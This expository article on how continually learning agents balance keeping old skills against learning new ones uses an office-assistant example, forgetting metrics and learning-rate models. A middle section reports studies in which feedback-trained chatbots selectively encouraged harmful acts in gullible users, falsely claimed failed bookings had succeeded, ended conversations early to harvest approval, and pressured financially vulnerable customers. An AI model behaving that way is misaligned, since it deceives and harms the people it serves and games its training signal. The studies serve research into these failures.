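# Stability and plasticity in agents that learn from several distinct populations

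## The setting, the two demands and how they are measured

Any system that keeps learning has to take in new material without losing the useful things it learned before. This is the stability–plasticity problem. It becomes harder when the material comes from several distinct populations, because a change that suits the newest population can worsen the fit to an earlier one.

Suppose a company runs an office assistant program that answers questions, drafts documents and adjusts itself when users correct it. Nurses use it first, then lawyers, then electricians. All three groups use the word "discharge", but nurses mean sending a patient home, lawyers mean release from a debt or duty, and electricians mean a battery running down. After some months with the electricians, the assistant may be good on batteries and poor on hospital paperwork. An assistant that hardly changed would still do well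 on the paperwork but would serve the electricians badly.

An *agent* is any such adaptive system, whether it learns by changing its *weights* (the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts) or by keeping notes. Each profession is a *group*, meaning a subpopulation of users, partners, sites or machines whose data or behaviour differ systematically from the others'. *Stability* means keeping useful performance on earlier groups while learning from later ones. *Plasticity* is the agent's ability to improve its performance on the current group.

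In *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem*, Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) count a drop in performance as a failure of stability only when new learning has damaged an ability that is still useful. If the hospital replaces its discharge form, for example, the assistant should drop the old one, so doing worse on the old form is not a failure of stability.

### Where the dilemma comes from

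Grossberg (2013), in *Adaptive resonance theory*, traces the term "stability–plasticity dilemma" to his own 1980 work and illustrates it with people's ability to learn a new friend's face without forgetting their family's faces. He adds that some learning should not be stable, because the settings an infant's brain uses to control its arm would get in the way once the arm has grown.

Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, stated the dilemma for networks that sort their inputs into categories without a teacher. Such a network has to learn about significant new events yet stay stable when irrelevant or often repeated ones occur. They argued that the part of their network that stores familiar categories could not do both alone, because it would either be too rigid to form new categories or endlessly recode the old ones. They therefore added another part, which detects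 an unfamiliar input and starts a search for a new category. Later papers often cite a 1987 article by the pair.

*Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* (McCloskey and Cohen, 1989) showed that an ordinary neural network could quickly forget old sums when it learned new ones. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviewed the results. The network first trained on the 17 sums involving a one (1+1 through 9+1, and 1+2 through 1+9) until it answered all of them correctly. It then trained on the 17 sums involving a two. Within one to five learning trials on the new sums, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%, although the new sums didn't contradict the old ones. Five more trials brought them to 1%, and by 15 trials none remained. People who learned lists of word pairs in a comparable experiment forgot the earlier pairs much more gradually.

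French attributes the interference to shared weights. The network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so changing them to learn the new sums also alters its answers to the old ones. Sharing weights also lets a network generalise to inputs it has never seen. An agent with entirely separate parts for each group would avoid the interference but lose much of what one group could teach it about the next.

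### Current, earlier and unseen groups

While the assistant learns from the electricians, its scores with them measure its plasticity, and its scores with the nurses and lawyers measure its stability. Neither set of scores measures how well it would do with harbour clerks, for whom "discharge" means unloading a ship. Developers can test this by making the clerks a *held-out group*, which they keep out of all training and use only to test generalisation. Learning from nurses might improve the assistant's performance with clerks, because both jobs involve forms and handovers, or worsen it, if the assistant now assumes that every discharge is a patient going home. This effect of learning from earlier groups on performance with later ones is called *forward transfer*.

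A score on a new group also depends on whether the agent may adapt before the test. Nekoei, Badrinaaraayanan and colleagues (2021), in *Continuous Coordination As a Realistic Scenario for Lifelong Learning*, trained agents to play the cooperative card game Hanabi with a succession of partners and tested them both ways. In a *zero-shot* test, the agent plays with a partner without any chance to adapt. In a *few-shot* test, it adapts over a few games with that partner before scoring begins. For the harbour clerks, the zero-shot score is the first morning's score, and a few-shot score might come after twenty corrected answers. "Few" has no fixed size, so a few-shot result means little unless the experimenters state how much adaptation they allowed.

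Once an agent has adapted to a held-out group, that group is no longer a new one to test it on, unless the agent loses what it learned. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, avoided this problem while training language models on a repeating cycle of eight languages. At the end of each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, recorded how fast its errors fell, and discarded the changes, so Vietnamese was just as new to the model at the next test. Each test used 5 billion tokens (chunks of text), which is far from "few", but the amount was fixed and stated, so the tests were comparable.

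If the nurses come back after a year and the assistant fails them on the first morning, it may still recover faster than it learned the first time. French describes a "savings" measure, which records how long a network needs to relearn old material. Networks that appeared to have lost everything often relearned it very quickly, although later work found cases of more severe loss.

### One after another, mixed together, or in parallel copies

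Nurses, lawyers and electricians could arrive one after another, as in the example. They could all use the assistant in the same weeks, so that each update draws on a mixture of their requests. Or each profession could have its own copy that learns only from that profession, and the company could keep the copies separate or merge them from time to time.

*Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning* (Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, 2017) shows how much the order of training matters in an experiment on images of handwritten digits. The experiment used 20 versions of the task, each with the digits rotated by a different fixed angle and with 1,000 training images. After one pass through the images, a network that saw all versions shuffled together reached an average accuracy of 0.83, while the same network reached 0.53 when it saw the versions one after another. With five passes, accuracy rose to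 0.89 for the shuffled network and fell to 0.43 for the sequential one.

They also trained 20 separate networks, one per version, which reached 0.56 after one pass and 0.67 after five. These networks were much smaller than the shared one and each saw a twentieth of the data, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of separation itself. The comparison between shuffled and sequential training is better controlled, since it used the same network and images.

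French describes a similar effect in rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds into a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They adjusted to the return to 40 seconds no faster than they had adjusted to the change to 8, as if they had retained nothing from the early training. Rats that had first learned both intervals together could later switch between them quickly.

Shuffling is therefore an easy remedy when data from every group is available at the same time. An agent in use cannot rely on shuffling, because it has no data from people who have not yet arrived.

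### Does the agent know which group it faces?

The same input may need different outputs in different tasks. "Explain the discharge procedure", for example, has no single right answer. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato therefore attach a label, called a task descriptor, to every example. Many experiments also supply this label during testing, which makes the test easier. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, give the example of a network that learns the ten digits two at a time. If the experimenter reveals that an image belongs to the last pair, the network only has to choose between 8 and 9. Without that label, it must choose among all ten digits, including digits it never saw together during training.

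A label is also different from a signal that something has changed. Meinert and colleagues distinguish knowing a task's identity, which can guide the agent's behaviour, from knowing where one task ends, which can help determine when to consolidate learning. They want agents to manage without being given either. An agent can still infer who is probably asking from a mention of wards or fuse boxes.

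The distinction affects how to interpret a falling score. If the assistant answers a nurse's question with advice about batteries, it may have lost the hospital procedure, or it may still have it but fail to recognize that a nurse is asking. Meinert and colleagues count only the loss as forgetting. One check is to tell the assistant the user's profession and see whether the score returns to its earlier level.

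### The score matrix

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato proposed testing the agent on every group each time it finishes training on one. The results form a matrix with entries a(i,j), the score on group j after training on group i. Each row is a moment in the agent's history and each column follows one group through time. Here is an invented matrix for the assistant, with scores between 0 and 1:

| | Nurses (A) | Lawyers (B) | Electricians (C) | Harbour clerks (D, held out) |
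|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| After training on B | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| After training on C | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.48 |

Before any training, the assistant scored 0.40 on the harbour clerks. The four measures below follow the formulas of Nekoei and colleagues, who applied them to card-playing partners instead of professions.

The *average score* after group t is the mean of a(t,j) over the groups met so far. After the electricians it is (0.60 + 0.75 + 0.90) / 3 = 0.75. An assistant that scored 0.75 with each profession would have the same average, so the average does not show how poorly the assistant now does with the nurses.

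*Forgetting* is the fall from the best score the agent reached on an earlier group to its score on that group now. For group j after training on group t, it is max a(l,j) − a(t,j), where l runs over the training stages before t. The nurses' score has fallen from 0.90 to 0.60, a loss of 0.30, and the lawyers' from 0.88 to 0.75, a loss of 0.13, so average forgetting is 0.215. Chaudhry and colleagues, who proposed the measure, explain that they start from the best earlier score to include improvements that were later lost. If accuracy on a task is 0.7 just after training on it, then 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 as training on other tasks proceeds, the loss is 0.2 from the first score and 0.3 from the best.

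The *average future score* is the mean of a(t,j) over the groups still to come in the sequence. After the nurses it is (0.50 + 0.40) / 2 = 0.45. After the lawyers only the electricians remain, and the average is again 0.45, although the electricians' own score has risen from 0.40 to 0.45. The average therefore depends on which groups remain. Because it averages scores rather than gains, it also includes whatever the agent could do at the outset. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato define forward transfer more strictly, by taking the score on each group just before its turn and subtracting the score of an untrained network. If the assistant had started at 0.40 with both lawyers and electricians, its forward transfer would be (0.10 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.075.

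The *change on held-out groups* is the final score minus the score before training, averaged over all held-out groups. For the harbour clerks it is 0.48 − 0.40 = 0.08. It was 0.10 after the training on lawyers, so the training on electricians lowered the clerks' score by 0.02. The forgetting measure doesn't count this drop, because the assistant never trained on clerks. One held-out group is also weak evidence, since the clerks may happen to resemble the lawyers.

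The best time to stop training therefore depends on which population the agent meets next. For the harbour clerks it was after training on the lawyers, for the nurses it was at the start, and for the electricians it was at the end.

### Why low forgetting proves little

If the company had frozen the assistant after its work with the nurses, every later row would repeat the first, with 0.90 for nurses, 0.50 for lawyers and 0.40 for electricians. Forgetting would be zero, but the average score would be 0.60 instead of 0.75, and the electricians would have an assistant less than half as good as the one they got. Meinert and colleagues warn that an agent can appear stable because it has stopped updating. Replaying all past experience or keeping a separate model for every task can also make an agent look stable, but storage, model size or computation then grows with each new task.

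Forgetting should be reported with a measure of new learning. One such measure is *learning accuracy*, the average of the scores on each group right after training on that group, which is the mean of the matrix's diagonal. *Fine-Grained Gradient Restriction* (2024) reports it together with the final average. The assistant that kept learning has a learning accuracy of (0.90 + 0.88 + 0.90) / 3, or about 0.89, and the frozen one has 0.60.

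Chaudhry and colleagues use a stricter measure called *intransigence*. They train a reference model on the data from all groups so far together, then subtract the agent's score on the newest group from the reference model's. If such a model scored 0.92 on the electricians, the learning assistant would have an intransigence of 0.02 and the frozen one 0.52. But the reference model needs all the old data, which a continually learning agent often lacks.

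The rotated digits show the trade-off in real data. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report the average change in accuracy on each version between the end of its own training and the end of the whole sequence. For the network that learned the versions in sequence, the change was −0.08 with one pass through the images and −0.40 with five. Adding those losses back to the final averages gives a learning accuracy of roughly 0.61 with one pass and 0.81 with five. The extra practice made the network much better at each version as it learned it, but left it with a lower final average than one pass did. The 20 separate networks lost no accuracy, but after five passes they averaged 0.67, compared with 0.89 for the network trained on shuffled data.

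Even a full matrix misses a drop in score that happens just after a switch between groups and recovers before the next test, because the agent is tested only at the end of each group's training. More frequent tests add rows that show how scores change during that training.

### How deployed language-model agents adapt

Most language models today do not change their weights from one conversation to the next. Meinert and colleagues describe the common practice as training a model and then deploying it with fixed parameters. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, a user's praise or complaint in a chat does not affect the weights, which offers some protection. If every piece of feedback changed the model, hostile users could push it into bad behaviour, and enough updates from well-meaning users would erode its original training.

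Developers adapt these systems in other ways. They can retrain the model periodically on old and new data together, which is slow and expensive. They can train an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights for one user, group or task, while the main model stays fixed. Transformer notes that Google lets business customers adapt its Gemini models this way, and that the technique works better for small changes than for large new skills. They can also have the system store notes from earlier conversations in a separate database and consult them later.

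Retraining the office assistant would mean mixing the records of all three professions. Adapters would require one add-on per profession and a way to tell which one to switch on. Stored notes would leave the weights unchanged, but the assistant could still serve the nurses worse if it overwrote their notes or failed to find them. The score matrix applies to all of these arrangements because it requires only the agent's answers.

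## How an agent comes to fit one group too closely

We cannot tell from the final scores in the invented matrix what the assistant learned from the electricians. It may have learned chance patterns in the few requests it saw, or habits that are real among electricians but useless elsewhere. It may also have learned to tell the professions apart and answer each differently, so the average score over all users could be good while one profession gets bad advice. More data from electricians would correct only the chance patterns.

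### Noise in a small sample

Suppose 60% of electricians prefer short answers to long ones. If the assistant asks ten of them, there is about a one-in-six chance that most of the ten prefer long answers, in which case the assistant will adjust in the wrong direction. If it asks a hundred, the chance is below 2%.

A small sample also gives each wrong label a lot of weight. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) simulated a shopping agent that retrains itself every night. The agent, a small language model, attempted 30 tasks a day, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt in words. A separate model used these reactions to select which attempts the agent would train on that night. When users gave up politely, one version of this model classified their remarks as approval. Three of the five runs with that version collapsed after the agent trained on those failed attempts on the first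 night.

The next version of the judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. For two weeks, four of its five runs performed close to an agent trained on the true outcomes, but they later got worse with few correct examples to train on. Across 97 two-week runs, the larger the share of failures among the accepted examples, the worse the agent ended up (a rank correlation of −0.81). These runs used simulated users and very small models, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger systems.

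More data helps only when the errors are random. In another of Kongsilp's tests, the simulated customers could not see whether the agent had carried out their request, and 80% of the agent's training examples were failures for which customers had thanked it. With more examples from the same customers, the agent would have learned the same mistake.

### Conventions that work with only one partner

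An agent can also learn something that is true of one group but false of all others. The clearest examples are *conventions*, which are arbitrary ways of acting or speaking that work only if both sides follow them.

The card game Hanabi depends heavily on conventions between partners. Players can see everyone's cards except their own, so they rely on hints from their partners. Together they try to build five stacks, one per colour, for a maximum of 25 points. *Improving Zero-Shot Coordination Performance Based on Policy Similarity* (Yu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hint of "blue" that tells the partner to play the first card from the left. Two agents that train together can settle on this code, which isn't in the rules, because it saves hints, and it keeps earning them points as long as they play together. A new partner will take "blue" as information about blue cards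 and may play the wrong card, or none.

Such codes form easily in *self-play*, where an agent trains with copies of itself or with one fixed set of partners. Further games with the same partners only confirm the code, so they don't help the agent play with strangers. Similarly, each additional electrician will confirm the office assistant's electrical reading of "discharge".

Self-play agents can reach superhuman scores with the partners they trained with. Yu and colleagues trained ten agents with each of three self-play methods, starting each agent from a different random seed, and then had agents trained separately by the same method play together. The average scores for the three methods were 13.6, 7.7 and 14.1 points out of 25. Single games can end at zero, because under the game's usual rules a team that makes three wrong plays loses all its points.

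Yu and colleagues measured how often a new partner would have made the same move as the agent's training partner in the same situation. Agents' scores with new partners rose almost linearly with this similarity, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.91. An agent's score with one new partner therefore depends heavily on which partner the tester picks.

Guided by the same measure, the researchers replaced a fifth of the partner's moves with random ones late in training, so that the agent could not rely so completely on the partner's habits. The average scores with strangers rose to 15.7, 11.4 and 14.7, although the last gain is small compared with the uncertainty. They also shuffled the card colours during training, which should stop a code like "blue means leftmost" from forming. In their tests this lowered the averages, which suggests that colour codes were not the only obstacle. Another approach,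 described in a later section, is to train with a succession of different partners.

### Recognising a group and treating it differently

An agent that relies on a convention fails visibly when it meets a stranger. But if it can recognise who it is dealing with, it can behave well with most people and badly with a few, and its average score will barely change.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulation that produced this behaviour. The researchers took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and trained it to win the approval of simulated users. In their therapy-style setting, a user described a problem such as gambling, drinking or theft, and the chatbot replied. A second copy of the same model played the user and rated the reply from 1 to 10. After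 each round of conversations, the researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated ones, then repeated the process with the updated chatbot.

Some of the simulated users were "gameable", meaning that the chatbot could win their approval with harmful replies. They gave high ratings when it endorsed what they already wanted to do, while the others preferred sound advice. The chatbot also saw background notes on each user, which included hints that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the therapist and that the others made their own decisions.

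A chatbot trained to win users' approval learned to encourage harmful behaviour in "gameable" users, who approved of such encouragement, even when they made up only 2% of users. It gave the rest appropriate advice, because treating everyone the same way would have lost it the approval of one group or the other. In one example, a pharmacist with a gambling habit considered taking medication from work and selling it, and a trained chatbot called the plan clever.

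If such a chatbot harmed every gameable user and nobody else, the overall rate of harm would be 2%, and a tester who sampled 50 users at random would find no gameable user more than a third of the time. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not reveal the problem either, because the chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same on them as the original model.

The chatbot did not need the notes about gullibility to learn whom to target. In follow-up experiments, half of the users were gameable, and the researchers changed the clue that identified them. When the only clue was a preference for red over blue, the chatbot learned to target the users who preferred red faster than it had learned to target those described as gullible. Williams and colleagues suspect that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful. When the opening messages were identical, the chatbot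 had to work out the user's type from the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

The researchers tried two mitigations. They mixed ordinary safety examples into the training, up to three quarters of the data, which did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved scores on the standard tests. They also had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each update. Filtering often reduced the harm, but none of the four versions they tried was clearly best. It also changed the form of the deception in one setting, where the chatbot was supposed to book tickets with a tool that always failed and users disliked hearing about errors. The chatbot trained with the filter learned to talk users out of booking, instead of lying that the booking had succeeded as it did without the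 filter.

These experiments were simulations with a small model that is now old. The researchers found that training on gameable feedback also produced harmful behaviour in another model family, with models of up to 27 billion weights, but they did not test whether the behaviour stayed selective in those runs. They conclude that such behaviour can emerge, but do not estimate how often it does.

Larger models do not reliably avoid the problem. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, repeated the design with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion weights and equal numbers of gameable and other users. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated the gameable users. In the therapy setting, larger models showed a smaller gap (a correlation of −0.84 with size). But larger models showed a larger gap when a general chatbot advised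 people who were considering something harmful for the first time (+0.81) and when it answered political questions (+0.72).

Eshuijs and colleagues traced the reversal to differences between the settings. In the therapy setting, the model plays a therapist and receives an explicit description of the user's character. In the other two, it is a general assistant and must infer the user's type from how they write. Larger models are plausibly better at inferring this, and also more cautious when the role and the warning signs are obvious. Even the largest of these models is small by current standards, so the trend may not continue.

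### Training on real users' reactions

Companies have also trained chatbots on reactions from real users. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the heart emoji that users can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot. Hearts seemed a useful signal because new users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be active a week or two later. The researchers trained one model to predict which replies would receive a heart, then trained the chatbot to score well on that prediction and on measures of helpfulness and safety.

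In a live test, the chatbot version that weighted users' hearts most heavily received 28% more of them than the version that ignored them. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the chatbot exploited this by ending conversations unnecessarily. The share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, it asked about half as many follow-up questions, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%. A version that gave hearts a third of that weight received 9.7% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.

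Only about one message in a thousand receives a heart, and hearts cluster in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing. Training on hearts therefore fits the chatbot to the people who give them and the moments when they do, but everyone else uses the same chatbot. Han and colleagues found the largest gains in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. They broke down their results by type of conversation, not by type of user, so the experiment cannot show whether the chatbot treated vulnerable people differently.

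*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), another account of training chatbots in production, describes a problem closer to the favourite-colour experiment. The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model trained to predict reactions could do well by detecting the type of conversation without judging the quality of the reply. The developers did not train the chatbot directly on these predictions and used them only as an additional score when ranking candidate replies. This shortcut relies on the type of conversation rather than the type of person, but a company that trained a chatbot on such predictions could reward group membership in the same way.

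### When one average serves nobody in the minority

An agent can also fail a group by ignoring the differences between groups. Suppose 80% of the assistant's users are nurses and 20% are lawyers, and it must answer all of them in one style. Nurses rate short answers 0.8 and long ones 0.6, while lawyers rate short answers 0.3 and long ones 0.9. Short answers have the higher average rating, 0.70 to 0.66, so the lawyers get a style they rate at 0.3. If the assistant gave each profession its preferred style, the average would be 0.82.

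The usual way of training language models on human preferences has this weakness because it combines everyone's judgments into a single objective. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, tested the effect with real ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. Their algorithms received only one simulated choice between two coffees per person and used these choices to learn how often to serve each coffee. The researchers then compared each group's satisfaction under the learned rule with its satisfaction under the best single rule for that group. They call the ratio of the second to the first the *distortion*. A distortion of 1.28 means that the group's best rule would have given it 28% more satisfaction.

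Learning one rule for everyone raised satisfaction in the whole population, compared with serving the four coffees equally often, but lowered it in several subgroups. Distortion in the worst-served group averaged 1.28 with a standard method for learning a single rule, which was worse than the 1.12 from equal servings, which involve no learning. When Brodkey and colleagues let the rule depend on which groups a person belonged to, such as age or coffee expertise, the figure fell to 1.08. They call the study exploratory, and they chose the groups partly by looking at a reserved sample of the ratings.

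A model can fit one group at the expense of others even when all the groups are the same size. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju et al., 2026) simulated 60 raters, of whom 20 preferred concise answers, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. A single model trained on everyone's preferences predicted the best-served group's choices 56% of the time, but its accuracy for the other two groups was 40% and 41%, worse than the 50% expected from guessing. When the researchers sorted the data into three clusters and trained a separate model on each, accuracy rose to between 64% and 73%. They call the best-served group the majority, but the groups were equal in size, so the result must come from conflicting preferences rather than group size. The experiment was also very small, with only a quarter of the raters kept for testing.

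An average can hide what a minority needs. Fu, Pang and Kawahara (2025), in *Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, studied 1,300 emotional-support conversations in which people seeking help rated the replies. The majority gave high ratings to 94% of replies that addressed feelings and 91% of replies that offered questions, information or suggestions. For the minority, the figures were 44% and 33%. The choice of reply mattered more to the minority, but they supplied under a fifth of the conversations. However, Fu and colleagues defined the minority as people who gave few high ratings, so the low figures are to be expected, and the group may have little in common except dissatisfaction.

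An agent usually has to distinguish between groups to serve minorities better, and the chatbot in the therapy simulation also learned to do this. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues for adapting to individuals but warns that a model that knows a user's values and emotional weaknesses could tailor manipulation to them. Whether the adaptation helps or harms depends largely on the feedback. A coffee drinker's rating is a good measure of how much they liked the coffee, but a gambler may approve of bad advice. Using separate adapters for each group, discussed later, would not make the gambler's feedback more reliable.

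### Telling the mechanisms apart in data

An average over all users cannot distinguish between these failures. The table shows the expected pattern for each failure alone, although a real agent may have several at once.

| Failure | New members of the same group | A held-out group | The same request with the group's cue swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in a small sample | Low score that rises with more data from the group | Low score | Little change |
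| A convention of one group | High score | Low score where the convention does not hold | Little change |
| Different treatment of a recognised group | High ratings but harmful answers | Normal, unless the group shares the cue | The answer changes |
| One average for everyone | High or low, depending on the group | High or low, depending on how close it is to the average | Little change |

Scoring each group separately is the obvious first step, but the scores must measure the right thing. The gameable users in the therapy simulation were satisfied, so their ratings would not have revealed a problem even when broken down by group. Eshuijs and colleagues avoided this by using one model to simulate the users' ratings and another to judge how harmful each reply was.

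Testing the assistant with new members of a familiar group helps distinguish noise it has learned from the group's conventions. If it does poorly with electricians it has never worked with, it has probably learned quirks of the particular electricians in its training sample. If it does well with them but poorly with harbour clerks, it has learned something specific to electricians. Testers should use several held-out groups, because in Yu and colleagues' results much depends on how closely an unfamiliar partner resembles the training partner.

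To find out whether the agent treats a recognised group differently, testers can send it the same request twice and change only the cue that identifies the group. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, did this with customer-service assistants that had secret instructions to promote a particular option. One customer wrote that money was extremely tight, and an otherwise identical customer wrote that money was not an issue. The researchers counted how often the assistant used the customer's remark as a reason to take the promoted option. They then compared the two customers with and without the secret instruction:

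effect = (vulnerable with instruction − vulnerable without) − (control with instruction − control without)

The subtraction removes any difference that existed before the instruction, and any general increase in pressure on both customers. Across nine openly available models, the effect was 10.4 percentage points for customers short of money and 6.7 points for distressed ones. The models targeted customers who admitted knowing little about the subject slightly less than those who claimed to know it well. The behaviour came from an instruction, not from training on feedback, so these figures do not confirm the therapy result. The same comparison would work for a feedback-trained agent, tested before and after training instead of without and with the instruction.

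Swapping cues works only if the tester knows which cue to swap, and few testers would think to change a user's favourite colour, for example. If the agent identifies people by how they respond over several turns, changing a sentence in the first message will not reveal this, so testers have to run whole conversations with both kinds of user.

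## What the learning rate does when groups arrive one after another

The *learning rate* sets how far one update moves an agent's weights or estimates. When groups arrive one after another, it also determines how much of each group's influence remains after the agent learns from the next. A model with a single number shows most of the trade-off between stability and plasticity and can be solved exactly.

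### One number to learn

Suppose the office assistant has to learn only how long its answers should be. It keeps one estimate, θ, and each time a user shows a preference for some length x, it updates the estimate:

θ ← θ + η(x − θ)

When the learning rate η is 0.1, each observation moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that user's preference. The model is an illustration, simpler than any real assistant.

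Professions differ in the average length their users prefer. These averages have a mean, which we can set to zero, and a variance of 1. Within a profession, users' preferences vary around its average, also with variance 1. Professions arrive in random order, each supplies 50 observations, and the assistant gets no signal when the profession changes.

Every update multiplies the old estimate by 1 − η. After 50 updates, the weight left on everything before the current profession is

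a = (1 − η)^50

and the remaining 1 − a falls on the current profession. At η = 0.1, a is 0.005, so almost nothing remains of the earlier users. At η = 0.01, a is 0.61.

The quirks of individual users add noise. Each quirk enters with weight η and shrinks by the factor 1 − η at every later update. Over 50 observations, this noise has a variance of N(1 − a²), where N = η/(2 − η). After many professions, the variance of θ settles at a value V that one more profession leaves unchanged:

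V = a²V + (1 − a)² + N(1 − a²), which gives V = (1 − a)/(1 + a) + N

The average squared distances between the estimate and a profession's true average are then:

- for the current profession, after its 50 observations: a²(V + 1) + N(1 − a²)
- for a new profession, before any adaptation: 1 + V
- for the profession that left k professions ago: 1 + V − 2aᵏ(1 − a)

In the first formula, a²(V + 1) is what remains of the gap that existed when the profession arrived, and the rest is noise. In the third formula, aᵏ shrinks towards zero as k grows, so the assistant eventually serves an old profession no better than a new one.

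| Learning rate | Current group | Previous group | New group |
|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.5 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| η = 0.1 | 0.05 | 2.03 | 2.04 |
| η = 0.01 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 1.25 |
| η = 1/t, after 20 groups | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| η = 1/t, restarted for each group | 0.02 | 2.02 | 2.02 |

For comparison, an assistant that always used the common mean would have an error of 1 with every profession. No single estimate gives a lower average error for a profession the assistant has not encountered.

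A learning rate of 0.1 fits the current group much better than 0.01 does, but fits everyone else much worse. A rate of 0.5 is worse than 0.1 in every column, because the estimate moves halfway to each user's preference and mostly follows individual quirks. The current-group error is lowest, at 0.035, when the rate is about 0.06. Above that rate, faster learning makes the assistant worse for all three kinds of group, so there is no longer a trade-off.

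With η = 1/t, where t counts all observations so far, the estimate is the plain average of those observations. After 20 professions of 50 users, each profession has contributed a twentieth of the estimate, and the next observation moves the estimate less than a thousandth of the way toward it. This assistant forgets almost nothing, but it serves each profession only slightly better than the common mean would. If it restarts the count whenever a new profession arrives, it gets the best fit to the current profession, but it loses the earlier ones completely and needs to know when to restart.

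### A few observations can reverse the ranking

The slow learner (0.01) looks better than the fast one (0.1) with new groups, with an error of 1.25 against 2.04. That comparison allows no adaptation. After m observations from the new group, the error is b²(V + 1) + N(1 − b²), with b = (1 − η)^m:

| Observations from the new group | η = 0.1 | η = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.04 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 1.66 | 1.23 |
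| 2 | 1.36 | 1.20 |
| 3 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 1.02 |

The fast learner overtakes the slow one at the third observation and is far ahead after ten. It would therefore rank below the slow learner in a zero-shot test but above it in a few-shot test with three or more observations. The 1/t agent does best at the start, with 1.05, but improves only to 1.03 after ten observations.

These figures depend on the model's assumptions. If each profession resembled the one before it, the fast learner would start closer to the new group. If professions differed less from one another, or users within a profession differed more, the slow learner would look better. The most restrictive assumption is that a single estimate is used for everyone, so whenever electricians and nurses disagree, fitting one group better means fitting the other worse. A later section shows that giving each group its own estimate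 in the same model changes the result. A neural network has many weights, so some updates can help one group without hurting another.

### How the rate changes during training

The update rule above is a simple case of how neural networks learn. A network's *loss* measures how wrong its answers are on a batch of examples. The *gradient* gives the direction in which changing the weights raises the loss fastest. *Stochastic gradient descent* (SGD) subtracts the gradient times the learning rate from the weights. If the loss is half the squared distance between θ and x, SGD gives the update θ ← θ + η(x − θ).

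Developers rarely keep the rate constant. They usually start with a *warmup*, during which it climbs from near zero to a peak, and then let it decay so that the noise from individual batches averages out. A common choice is *cosine decay*, which follows half a cosine wave from the peak to a minimum over T steps:

η(n) = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πn/T))

Developers must choose T in advance to use this formula. By the end, the learning rate is close to its minimum, so a group that arrives afterwards barely changes the network. Developers can *re-warm* the network by raising the rate back to its peak and starting another cosine curve, which resembles restarting the 1/t count.

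*Warmup-stable-decay* schedules keep the rate constant for most of the run and lower it only near the end. *"Infinite"* schedules add a gradual descent from the peak to an intermediate rate, where it can stay for as long as new data arrives. Before each release, the developers copy the network and *anneal* the copy, which means lowering its rate quickly towards the minimum. They then continue training the original.

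Theory supports the idea that restarting the learning-rate decay for each task can increase forgetting. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) derives upper limits on forgetting under SGD for a constant rate, a decay that restarts with each task and a decay that continues across tasks. The limit falls when steps for the new task also help the old one. It also includes a term that depends on the squares of the learning rates. With 50 updates per task, this term grows with each later task in proportion to 50 for a constant rate and 1.98 for a restarted decay. For a continuous decay, moving from the 19th task to the 20th adds only 0.00005 on the same scale.

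These limits cover forgetting but not new learning. If the learning rate has been falling since the first group, the agent takes very small steps when learning from the twentieth, as in the 1/t row of the table.

### Early evidence from image classifiers

In *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning* (2020), Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues argued that ordinary training choices affect forgetting as much as special methods do. Their argument begins with a network that has finished learning task 1 and sits at a minimum of that task's loss. Learning task 2 then moves the weights by Δw. Near the minimum, the rise in the loss on task 1 is approximately

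½ Δwᵀ H Δw ≤ ½ λ ‖Δw‖²

where H is a matrix describing how the loss curves around the minimum, λ is its largest curvature and ‖Δw‖ is the distance moved. Forgetting therefore depends on how steep the valley is and how far the network moves from its floor. Moving twice as far in the same direction quadruples the rise.

A high learning rate at the start tends to lead the network into a wide valley of the loss, where curvature is low, and a low rate later keeps it from moving far. Mirzadeh and colleagues therefore proposed a "stable" recipe with a high initial rate that falls after every task, small batches, and *dropout*, which randomly switches off some of the network's units during training.

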